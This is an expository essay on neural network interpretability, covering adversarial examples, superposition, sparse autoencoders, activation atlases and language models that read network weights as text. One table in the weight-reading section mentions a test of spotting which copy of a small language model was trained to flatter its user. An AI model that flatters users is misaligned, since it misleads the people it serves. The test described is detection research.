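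5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
6. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

A fixed rule might move every label one place down the list, so that all the dogs get the label "frog". To a person, the result is a set of dog photographs with "frog" written under them. These are the accuracies on ordinary test pictures:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
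|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where the new network got 43.7% of CIFAR-10 right. Guessing gives 10%. If the network had learned from the visible animals, it would have labelled real dogs "frog" and got almost everything wrong. It must have learned something from the altered pictures of dogs that is also present in real pictures of frogs.

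A companion experiment removed these features instead. Ilyas and colleagues took a network trained to resist small alterations and rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that network used. A new network given only ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures was also much harder to fool, so some of the weakness comes from the pictures, not just the training method.

On this evidence, a network can classify ordinary photographs correctly by relying on a pattern that nobody perceives. Ilyas and colleagues argue that while a network relies on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. An explanation that mentioned only the spots would be easy to follow but would leave out part of the real criterion.

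### Objections to the experiment

Other researchers repeated and challenged the work in *Distill*. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that visible cues account for part of the result with random labels. The small alterations can add a faint trace of the new label's ordinary appearance, such as its typical colours. A simple classifier that used only robust features learned enough from these traces to get 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test pictures right. (Goh compares this with an accuracy of 88%, but that is the ImageNet figure, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.) With the fixed rule, the same classifier got only 6.81% right, which is worse than guessing, so the fixed-rule result is safer to rely on.

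Wrong labels can teach a network even when nobody alters the pictures, as Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, demonstrated. He trained a network briefly, had it label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on those mistakes alone reached 49.7% on ordinary test pictures. He concludes that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, so that the new network partly copies the old one. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a network that labels a horse "frog" because of its green background. A second network could learn from this mistake that green goes with frogs, which is often true. This seems right to me as an account of the mechanism

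, and it means that the copying works only because the first network had picked up something useful.

The most important objection comes from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He altered pictures to fool one network while keeping ten others, trained on the same task, correct. The alterations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but almost never fooled a newly trained network:

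| | Standard alterations | Nakkiran's alterations |
|---|---|---|
| New network also fooled | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Trained on the altered set: correct on ordinary pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Trained on the altered set: followed the fixed rule instead | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on his altered pictures learned from the visible animals and labelled real dogs "frog". The alterations contained only quirks of one network and nothing useful about frogs. Even with standard alterations, the new network followed the visible animals more often than the hidden patterns in this test. With a different limit on the size of the alterations, it followed the hidden patterns more often, with 33.2% correct against 27.3% for the visible animals.

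Nakkiran also produced such quirks in a task with no hidden patterns. A network had to tell black squares from white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. With a sensible boundary, the answer would stay the same even if every pixel changed by up to 0.9. After training long enough to memorise the wrong labels, the network changed its answer for almost every test image when the pixels changed by 0.01.

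In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that some adversarial examples are bugs, by which they mean that the examples exploit a network's sensitivity to patterns that don't help it classify new pictures. They say they never meant to deny this. They claim that fixing every bug would still leave the adversarial examples that exploit useful features.

The static labeled "cheetah" could reflect either a fault or a criterion people do not share. A good first test would be to show it to other networks, since they rarely share one network's quirks. Nguyen and colleagues ran that test only on patterned images, and other networks gave many of them the same labels. Those images fit a useful criterion that fails outside its range, because stripes do help to identify school buses. That explanation is plausible for the static but unproven.

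### Images that look like noise

Later work used images closer to static. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until an ordinary network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a real picture. The resulting images still look like noise to people. The researchers trained new networks on these images and tested them on real ones. For Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, a network trained on the noise-like images and their labels was 64.5% as accurate as one trained on real photographs. Images that people see as noise can evidently carry a good deal of information about real objects.

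But the information was of little use to other training methods. A diffusion model learns without labels, by restoring images corrupted with noise. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained one on the noise-like images and then fitted a simple classifier to its internal responses, the classifier reached only 14.1% of the accuracy it had with real photographs. With images built from robust features, the figure was 86.1%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not real features of the objects.

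That conclusion depends on a demanding definition, in which a feature is truly useful only if it helps under every training method. A pattern that predicts labels in new photographs is useful for labelling, even if it doesn't help under other methods. The researchers had also extracted the patterns from a network trained with labels, which gave that method an advantage. Still, the result narrows the group that shares the criterion, which may be common among networks trained with labels but not shared by other networks or by people.

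*A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, from July 2026, measured the gap between people and a network directly. Five people tried to name the objects in its altered pictures, which came from CIFAR-10 this time and which a ResNet-18 still labelled correctly. The table also gives their results for random noise of the same size:

| Size of alteration | 0 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
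| People correct | 85% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People correct, random noise | 85% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |

At size 16, a typical pixel value has changed by about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time. Only five people took part, giving 12 to 23 judgements at each altered level, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the fall from 85% to 8% is too large to be due to chance. The pilot can't show whether the chosen alterations hide objects from people better or worse than random noise.

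Each step of the alteration lowers the loss for the correct label, so the search may add new evidence for "dog" while it destroys the visible dog. This means a correct label doesn't show that the network still detects the original object. Other networks often don't respond to the added evidence. A VGG-11, a network of a different design, labelled 48.5% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. In the ImageNet version of the test, a second network's accuracy fell to zero. Much of what kept the first network confident was therefore specific to that network, like Nakkiran's bugs.

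### Useful patterns without names

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner connects these findings with an old puzzle about which properties people should use in predictions. He recounts that Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. People predict that future emeralds will be green, but the evidence fits "grue" equally well. Goodman concluded that the only reason to favour "green" is that people have long used it. W. V. Quine added that evolution shaped people to notice properties that had helped their ancestors survive.

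A network has no evolutionary ancestry, and training lets it use any property that lowers the loss. Buckner notes that Quine's argument gives people a reason to trust their own sense of similarity but no reason to reject other properties that predict well. Quine even expected mature sciences to stop relying on that sense. If networks can predict how proteins fold from patterns that people can't grasp, a scientist might do better to use the patterns than to dismiss them as errors.

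Buckner also describes a possibility between real patterns and random noise: the artefact, a regular pattern that an instrument produces as it processes a signal. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, reliably indicates a bright light near the camera's view, but it is not an object in the scene. Some features that networks use may be artefacts in this sense, and he argues that researchers need a theory of how they arise before deciding which to trust. The finding that noise-like features help one training method and not others is what one would expect if those features were artefacts, but it doesn't prove that they are.

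Some non-robust features, which are easy to disturb, may still be interpretable. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that certain small patterns seem meaningless by themselves but are entangled with features that people recognise. It distinguishes them from patterns that are accidents of the dataset and have no connection with anything recognisable.

Where no such connection exists, a person who reads a network's criterion may have no word for what it picks out. They could call the faint sum of pixel differences "cheetahness", but they still couldn't tell by looking whether a picture has it. They would have to compute the sum, using the network's own weights to check the network. They could also measure how often the property goes with real cheetahs in new photographs, without understanding the property. A good result would justify using it on similar photographs, but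 wouldn't be evidence about how static should be labeled.

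## Reading the parts of a network: units, features and circuits

Some of the things a network uses may have no name, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the insides of networks, have found many that do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach as reverse engineering in three steps: split the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess.

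Units are the obvious parts to start with. Zeiler and Fergus examined AlexNet in 2014 and found that its early layers detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns (described in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Much of the later work used InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Nguyen and colleagues had tested. After studying individual units for thousands of hours, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues concluded in *Zoom In* (2020) that most units respond to something a person can understand. They called the claim speculative, and many researchers doubted it.

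### Finding what excites a unit

The main tool is feature visualisation, which makes an image that raises one unit's output as much as possible. Researchers start from random noise and keep changing every pixel slightly until the output stops rising. They follow the slopes to choose each change, as Nguyen and colleagues did to raise the confidence in a label.

Nguyen and colleagues mostly got images that nobody could recognise, and feature visualisation tends to produce similar images unless researchers add rules. One important rule is that the image must still excite the unit after a small shift or rotation. With such rules, the image is usually recognisable. But the rules also steer the search away from static, so a clear picture of a curve shows that curves excite the unit but doesn't rule out that static can too.

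In an early layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a family of units that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. According to *Curve Detectors*, optimising an image to excite one of these units produces curves every time, even when the optimisation also rewards variety. The units respond to curves in other images too. The ImageNet photographs that excite a unit most contain curves at its preferred angle, and drawn curves also excite it, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. As a photograph is rotated, one unit's response fades and the next unit's grows.

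### Reading a circuit from the weights

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and in the simplest case one unit represents one feature. A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. If a unit really detects curves, for example, its weights should show how it does so.

Most of their input comes from simpler curve and line units in earlier layers. Between an early curve unit and a later one there are 25 weights in a 5 × 5 grid, because the later unit takes in the early unit's output at 25 neighbouring positions in the picture. When both units prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid themselves form a curve. The weights around them are zero or slightly negative. A simplified grid for an arch, with invented numbers, could look like this:

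```
-0.1   0.4   0.4   0.4  -0.1
 0.4  -0.1  -0.1  -0.1   0.4
-0.1  -0.1  -0.1  -0.1  -0.1
-0.1  -0.1  -0.1  -0.1  -0.1
-0.1  -0.1  -0.1  -0.1  -0.1
```

Suppose the later unit adds a bias of −1 and then applies ReLU. If the early unit outputs 1 at the five positions along the arch and 0 elsewhere, the result is 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1, so the later unit is on. If a straight line makes the early unit output 1 all along the top row, the result is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 − 1 = 0, so the later unit stays off.

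A person who has read the grid can also predict the effect of an edit. Setting the three positive weights in the top row to zero would make the arch give 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, so the unit should stop responding to arches. In the real network, early units with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the curve, which makes the later unit more selective.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested this reading in *Curve Circuits* (2021) by building curve detectors and setting their weights by hand. The hand-made units responded approximately as the learned ones did across a range of radii and orientations. So for this small part of InceptionV1, people have written instructions that do nearly the same job as the learned weights.

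Larger circuits can be readable too. Over three layers, InceptionV1 processes dog heads that face left separately from dog heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. Some units respond to a head with a neck, but only when the head is on the correct side. This is evidence against the strong view that networks respond only to texture, since a unit for fur would not depend on which side the head is on. But Olah and colleagues also found more direct pathways from parts of a head to the later units, so the circuit doesn't show that the network needs a well-formed dog to classify an image as a dog.

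### Units with several meanings

Many units respond to more than one thing, and researchers call them polysemantic. Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The visualisations show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the unit isn't responding to some subtle property shared by cats and cars. Sharkey and colleagues note that neuroscientists have found similar cells in brains.

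Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to read. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them could reflect any of 25 possible connections. The weight might be positive because furry legs are evidence for an animal, and affect how the network processes pictures of cars only as a side effect.

Another circuit in InceptionV1 suggests how such units come about. One unit detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this car signal over several units that mostly respond to dogs, and has no unit just for cars. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They suggest that it saves units for more important tasks and does little harm as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together.

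### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition means that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, with one dimension per unit. The smallest case is two features stored in a single number. One feature pushes the number up and the other pushes it down. Applying ReLU to the number recovers the first feature, and applying ReLU to its negative recovers the second. This works when only one feature is present. When both are present at equal strength, they cancel out and both readings are zero.

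Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were common, the networks stored only the two most important. When the features were rarer, the networks stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, in directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

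Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72° apart. Suppose five invented features each have an arrow of length 1 pointing from the centre to a corner: spots at 0°, grass at 72°, whiskers at 144°, wheels at 216° and stitching at 288°. The network stores a picture by adding up the arrows of the features in it. It reads a feature by measuring how far the total reaches along that feature's arrow. Each arrow reaches cos 72° = 0.31 along its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 along the other two, so a picture with only spots gives a reading of 0.31 for grass and for stitching. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU removes these false readings. It also lowers the reading for spots from 1 to 0.69, which a later weight can scale up again.

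| Picture contains | Reading | Spots | Grass | Whiskers | Wheels | Stitching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | before bias and ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Spots | after | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass and stitching | before bias and ReLU | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Grass and stitching | after | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network misses both the grass and the stitching in the second picture and wrongly reports spots instead. If each feature appears independently in 10% of pictures, grass and stitching appear together in only 1%, so this mistake adds little to the training loss. Someone who deliberately chose pictures with both features could cause it every time.

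A polysemantic unit isn't proof of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that features can be at right angles to each other without lining up with the units. For example, two features with the arrows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) don't overlap, but each affects both units. Someone who knew the arrows could separate these features perfectly.

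### Separating features with sparse autoencoders

In a trained network, nobody knows the arrows in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to find them from the outputs of one layer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a simple version:

1. Record the layer's outputs, x, for many inputs.
2. Compute a longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(Wx + b), with one number for each candidate feature.
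3. Rebuild x by multiplying each candidate's arrow by its number in z and adding up the results.
4. Adjust W, b and the arrows to reduce a loss: the squared error of the rebuilt x, plus λ times the sum of the numbers in z.

The setting λ determines how strongly the loss penalises activity in z. In the pentagon, a picture with only spots leaves an arrow of length 1 pointing at 0°. The autoencoder could rebuild this arrow as 1 × spots, or as 1.62 × grass plus 1.62 × stitching, which also add up to an arrow of length 1 at 0°. The numbers in z total 1 for the first explanation and 3.24 for the second, so the loss is lower for spots, the correct explanation.

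For the picture with grass and stitching, the two features add up to an arrow of length 0.62 at 0°. The autoencoder can rebuild this arrow as 0.62 × spots, which is wrong but gives a lower loss than the correct answer, 1 × grass plus 1 × stitching. So the method depends on few features being present at once, and an image optimised to fool a network may well break this assumption.

Sparse autoencoders often find features that are easier to name, on ordinary inputs, than single units are. Bereska and colleagues note that Anthropic extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model, and that OpenAI had similar results with GPT-4. Raising or lowering the activation of such features changes a model's behaviour in predictable ways, which is evidence that the model uses them.

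It is harder to tell whether the features as a whole are the network's own. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose arrows had barely moved from their random starting positions scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's features. An accurate description of a feature isn't enough either, since the network may never use that feature.

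Sparse autoencoders also have known faults that would mislead someone trying to read a criterion. They can split one of the network's features into several. They can also let a specific feature absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for spots might stay off for cheetahs because a feature for cheetahs already covers their spots, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the network ignores them. Barez and colleagues add that training the same autoencoder from different random weights can produce different features.

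Finally, the rebuilt outputs don't fully match the originals. Researchers call the unexplained remainder dark matter, and it could include whatever makes the network classify static as a cheetah. The errors also accumulate when someone replaces several layers with their rebuilt versions.

### Whether superposition causes adversarial examples

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n arrows at right angles to one another, but the number of arrows that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlaps can therefore be much smaller than 0.31, but they can still add up. Suppose the arrow for spots has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 200 other arrows, and a slight change to a picture raises each of those features by 0.1. Each one adds 0.005 to the reading for spots, and together they add 1, as much as real spots would.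 Goodfellow and colleagues described the same kind of sum for pixels instead of features.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units. Making the features rarer led the networks to store more of them, and networks with more features per dimension were generally easier to attack. Conversely, adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, made the networks store fewer features.

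Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ResNet-18, a full-sized image network, is more indirect, because they couldn't set the amount of superposition in it. Instead, they compared versions that had been through different amounts of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust versions more accurately, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. Attacked images also activated more features than unaltered ones. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 features to 351 under a strong attack, but only to 128 under the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of another reason why the outputs of robust networks would be easier to rebuild, but that is weak support for superposition as the explanation.

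Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more precise prediction. In their toy network, a table of weights W turns the inputs into a smaller hidden layer, where each label has an arrow. They proved that the most effective small change for moving an input from label j to label k is proportional to

Wᵀ × (arrow of k − arrow of j)

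Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Each input number should change according to how much its arrow overlaps with the difference between the two labels, even if that number is evidence for a third label. The attacks that a search found pointed in nearly the predicted direction. Their similarity to it was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions average 0. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were labels, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

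The arrangement of the arrows also determined whether an attack on one network worked on others. Among separately trained toy networks, 98% of attacks transferred when the training data forced the networks into the same arrangement, compared with 5% when the data allowed different arrangements. This fits the earlier finding that networks trained on the same pictures often share their mistakes.

In image networks, the effect depended on how tightly the network had to pack its labels. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the ten labels. With two dimensions in that layer, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other labels with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16, although some attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't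 necessary for them.

Bereska and colleagues found a result that a simple link can't explain. They first measured the effective number of features, F. If p is a feature's share of the total activity in a sparse autoencoder, then

F = e^H, where H = −(sum of p × ln p over all features)

F is the effective number of features a network uses. Four equally active features give F = 4, but if one has 70% of the activity and three others have 10% each, F is only 2.56. Dividing F by the number of units measures superposition. If superposition were what made networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it. It did so on difficult tasks or in networks with little capacity, but on simple tasks with capacity to spare, F could rise even as the network became harder to fool. The measure relies on sparse autoencoders, so it may share their faults.

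The arrangement of the features may matter more than their number, which would reconcile these results. Gorton and Lewis saw vulnerability dip when features formed opposite pairs. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that the features a network drops under adversarial training overlap more with other features than the ones it keeps do, and that the ones it keeps are close to opposite pairs. Superposition is probably one of several causes of adversarial examples. These experiments didn't include fooling images, but the mechanism could also apply to them, since a search can produce combinations of features that never occur in photographs.

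### The whale, the baseball and the shark

People can find a mistake in a network's criterion without a complete account of the network. The best case against the claim that learned criteria can't be read is *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019). They found errors in InceptionV1 by looking at its hidden layers, then confirmed them with pictures.

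An activation atlas is a map of what one layer responds to. Carter and colleagues made theirs in five steps:

1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through the network. For each one, record the outputs of the layer's units at one random place in the picture.
2. Arrange the records on a flat map so that similar ones are close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the records in each square.
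4. Use feature visualisation to draw an image for each average.
5. Estimate how much each average raises or lowers every label's score, by multiplying each unit's output by the slope of the score and adding up the results.

The last step lets researchers compare two labels. When Carter and colleagues compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one of the images on the shark side looked like the red stitching of a baseball, and the label it supported most was "baseball". They concluded that the network used the same detector for red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

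If that was right, a baseball would count as evidence for a shark. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". They had read part of the criterion first and used it to predict a failure, whereas Khurshudov had started with a failure, the leopard-print sofa, and guessed at the criterion.

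They found other examples in the same way. The network apparently used its steam locomotive detector to recognise scuba divers' air tanks. It also treated noodles as evidence for a wok and against a frying pan, but adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan had a weaker effect. This fits the atlas, which placed noodles closer to the midpoint between the two labels.

To check that these pictures weren't just lucky, Carter and colleagues tried ten patches, each on 1,000 photographs. The patches changed the label to the intended one about 40% of the time, or about half the time when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each patch. That is a good result for failures that people worked out by looking, although computer-optimised patches work much more reliably. Carter and colleagues tested only one network, and not every pair of labels revealed an error of this kind.

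The atlas also shows only the combinations of unit outputs that its sample of photographs produced. The sample came from ImageNet's training pictures, so the atlas would miss any combination that only images of static produce.

### Tracing an answer in a language model

Much of this research has since moved to language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To read them, researchers often replace some layers with transcoders. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts a layer's outputs from the layer's inputs rather than from the outputs themselves. Its features therefore describe a step in the calculation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, in which features for "Michael Jordan" and "sport" may combine into one for a discussion about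 basketball.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to draw attribution graphs for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". The researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

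"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even in those cases, a graph captures only a small part of what the model did. The graph describes a version of the model with transcoders in it, and anything the transcoders fail to reproduce appears as an unexplained error.

Another approach is to train models that are easier to read from the start. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with the vast majority of their weights forced to be zero. Each unit then has a few dozen connections instead of thousands. To find the circuit for a task, the researchers cut the model down to the smallest circuit that could still do it.

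One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the right mark. Text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and text that opens with a double mark must close with a double one. The circuit does this in four steps:

1. It records single marks in one channel and double marks in another. A channel is one position in a list of numbers that every layer can read and add to.
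2. Two units turn this into a signal for "any quotation mark" and a signal for "single or double".
3. An attention step, which copies information from one token to another, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the last token.
4. The model predicts the matching mark.

This circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they deleted the circuit's few connections. A person can check the circuit's steps almost as easily as the hand-written cheetah program, and can use them to decide where to look for errors. For example, the third step has to find the opening quotation mark, so double-quoted text with an apostrophe in it would be a good test.

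At a fixed size, a sparser model, with more of its weights at zero, has simpler circuits but performs worse. Larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to read, but training them is inefficient. OpenAI's sparse models are much smaller than the leading models, and much of what the sparse models compute remains unexplained. For a harder task, working out the type of a variable in a program, the researchers could explain only part of the circuit, but this partial explanation helped to predict the model's behaviour.

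### Explaining one label and listing everything that triggers it

Suppose someone traces the label "cheetah" for a photograph to a feature for spots. They suppress the feature and the label changes, so they know the feature was needed for this answer. They still don't know which other features could produce the same label in another picture, or what else activates the spots feature (some kinds of static might). Tracing the cheetah static could explain that image too, but would leave the same questions open for the next image.

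More examples of the same kind don't show which method a network uses, because different methods can give the same answers on every input tried so far. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, studied a task in which a network decides whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One method is to sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10. Another is to look for duplicates, which is enough as long as no other numbers can occur. They built networks that used each method, and all of them were at least 96% accurate. But if someone could give such networks a list with 11 in place of 10, a perfect sorting method would answer "no" and a perfect duplicate method would answer "yes".

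Sun and Toneva could tell the two kinds of network apart by comparing their internal responses, so looking inside does show something that testing answers would miss. But they cite work showing that one circuit can fit several methods and that one method can fit several circuits. They think the field still has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

Even the curve units, which are among the best-understood parts of any image network, may respond to something other than curves. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't fully exclude some rare second kind of input. They also found many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. The effects of these weights may mostly cancel on photographs, but in an unusual image they could add up, as the small effects of single pixels can, and turn the unit on without any curve. Perhaps no image can do this, but someone who had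 read only the large weights couldn't rule it out.

The description "curve detector" would then be accurate for nearly every photograph but wrong for some images that people would see as static. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks, and this risk is greatest for someone who needs to know that a network will never give a particular label by mistake. Tracing a single example can reveal a fault in a criterion, as it did with the baseball, but showing that a criterion has no faults would require accounting for every input, including those that act through weights nobody has explained.

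## Language models that read weights as text

In November 2026, researchers at MIT directly tested whether anyone can read a network's criterion from its weights. They gave the weights of small networks as text to GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, and asked what each network had learned to do. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that Astra could often answer correctly, and that it could also repair networks and write new ones without training them. The researchers called this weight-space programming. Within weeks, others had repeated the work and tried it on harder cases.

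### Naming the game a network plays

Four of the networks had learned by trial and error to play simple versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 × 10 grid. Astra got the 17,253 weights of each network and no list of possible games. It couldn't run the network or any other code, but it named all four games correctly.

Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the prompt gave the language model some help by labelling the inputs. Each network takes in five grids, which the prompt identified as the agent (the player's piece), moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Five grids of 100 cells make 500 inputs, and each input has 32 weights into the first hidden layer. So 16,000 of the 17,253 weights belong to a known kind of object in a known place.

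Goedecke turned these weights into pictures with three lines of code. For each cell, the code combines the 32 weights into one number for their overall size and shows it as a colour. In the Breakout network, the large weights for the agent lie along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. He thinks most people could name at least three of the games from such pictures.

The pictures come from training, in which a first-layer weight's slope is a multiple of its input. If the paddle never enters a cell, the weights for that cell stay near their small starting values. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that the first layer is therefore close to a record of where each kind of object appeared.

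Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the test with Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Both models named the right game in 12 out of 12 attempts. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, so they had been using the weights and not just guessing from the labels.

The researchers then trained networks on three games that weren't in the original test. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine fixed holes and the player whacks one by choosing the "do nothing" action while next to it. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. An earlier network with less training had used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But Astra wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. In another game, the player is an asteroid that dodges shots from a spaceship.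 Astra described the moving hazards and the goal on the bottom row, but it never identified the spaceship as the source of the shots and called the game Frogger every time.

Astra did better in one of three attempts at the third game, where the player never leaves the middle row. It reasoned that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, and guessed correctly that they fire shots. Mostly, though, it could read where things are in a game but not what the actions do.

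### Other networks in the original study

Takehi and colleagues also tried three other reading tasks:

| Network | Weights | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a shape | 23,824 | Which shape? | 3 of 3 |
| Predicts text one character at a time | 7.2 million | Which language did it learn? | 6 of 6 attempts |
| Gemma 3 270M, a language model | 270 million | Which of two copies learned to flatter its user? | 0 of 4 attempts |
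| The same, with attention patterns visible | 270 million | The same | 3 of 3 pairs |

The first of these is much like the games. The last layer's weights connect directly to pixels, so they nearly form a picture of the shape. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that Astra drew outlines, while the networks draw filled shapes. He also notes that Astra's confidence in the languages was only 0.48 to 0.62, with three to choose from, and that guessing between two copies would be right all three times with a probability of one in eight.

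For both kinds of language model, Astra wrote Python programs to analyse the weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the report treats writing such programs as the same ability as reading printed numbers. His objection seems right, because human researchers also write programs that analyse weights, and one of Astra's methods, for finding the parts of a network that copy earlier text, was already in the literature on circuits. A program can multiply millions of numbers without error, so these results are weak evidence of what a reader can see in the numbers themselves.

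### Reading without a map

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5 and removed the grid. Its game networks take the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory as input, so their first layer has no layout to draw. Claude still named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, but it had another source of help in published lists of what many of these bytes hold in each game.

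Claude also recognised all ten of Kundu's untrained networks as untrained. But when he asked what data a network had learned from, Claude tended to give the most familiar answer. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts with his text models, although two of the three had learned Python code or Japanese in Latin letters.

Smaller language models can do some of this too. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got the model to name a game from the weights of the game's network. In a larger test, Goworek and colleagues found the same model was right in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights.

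Language models quickly get worse at reading a network's weights as the network grows, if the question depends on the whole calculation. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested Astra on networks that make clinical predictions. Without tools, it could read only networks of around a thousand weights, and its results varied between repeats. With larger networks, it correctly responded that it couldn't do the computation, and approximated instead. With a calculator, it accurately read networks of up to 38,401 weights, but it did just as well when it was given only the network's predictions, without the weights.

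This fits with Astra's success on networks of 17,253 weights, because naming a game takes little more than the layout of the first layer. But predicting what a network will do requires following the numbers through every layer.

### A satellite picture called "frog"

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers of about 125,000 weights, trained on five collections of pictures. Claude received every weight as text and had no tools. The prompt described the inputs only as red, green and blue, and didn't name the collections or their labels.

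Claude correctly named CIFAR-10 as the training data for two networks, with at least 90% confidence each time. It had found real evidence in the last layer of each network, where seven hidden units have weights of one sign to the four vehicle outputs (0, 1, 8 and 9) and of the opposite sign to the six animal outputs.

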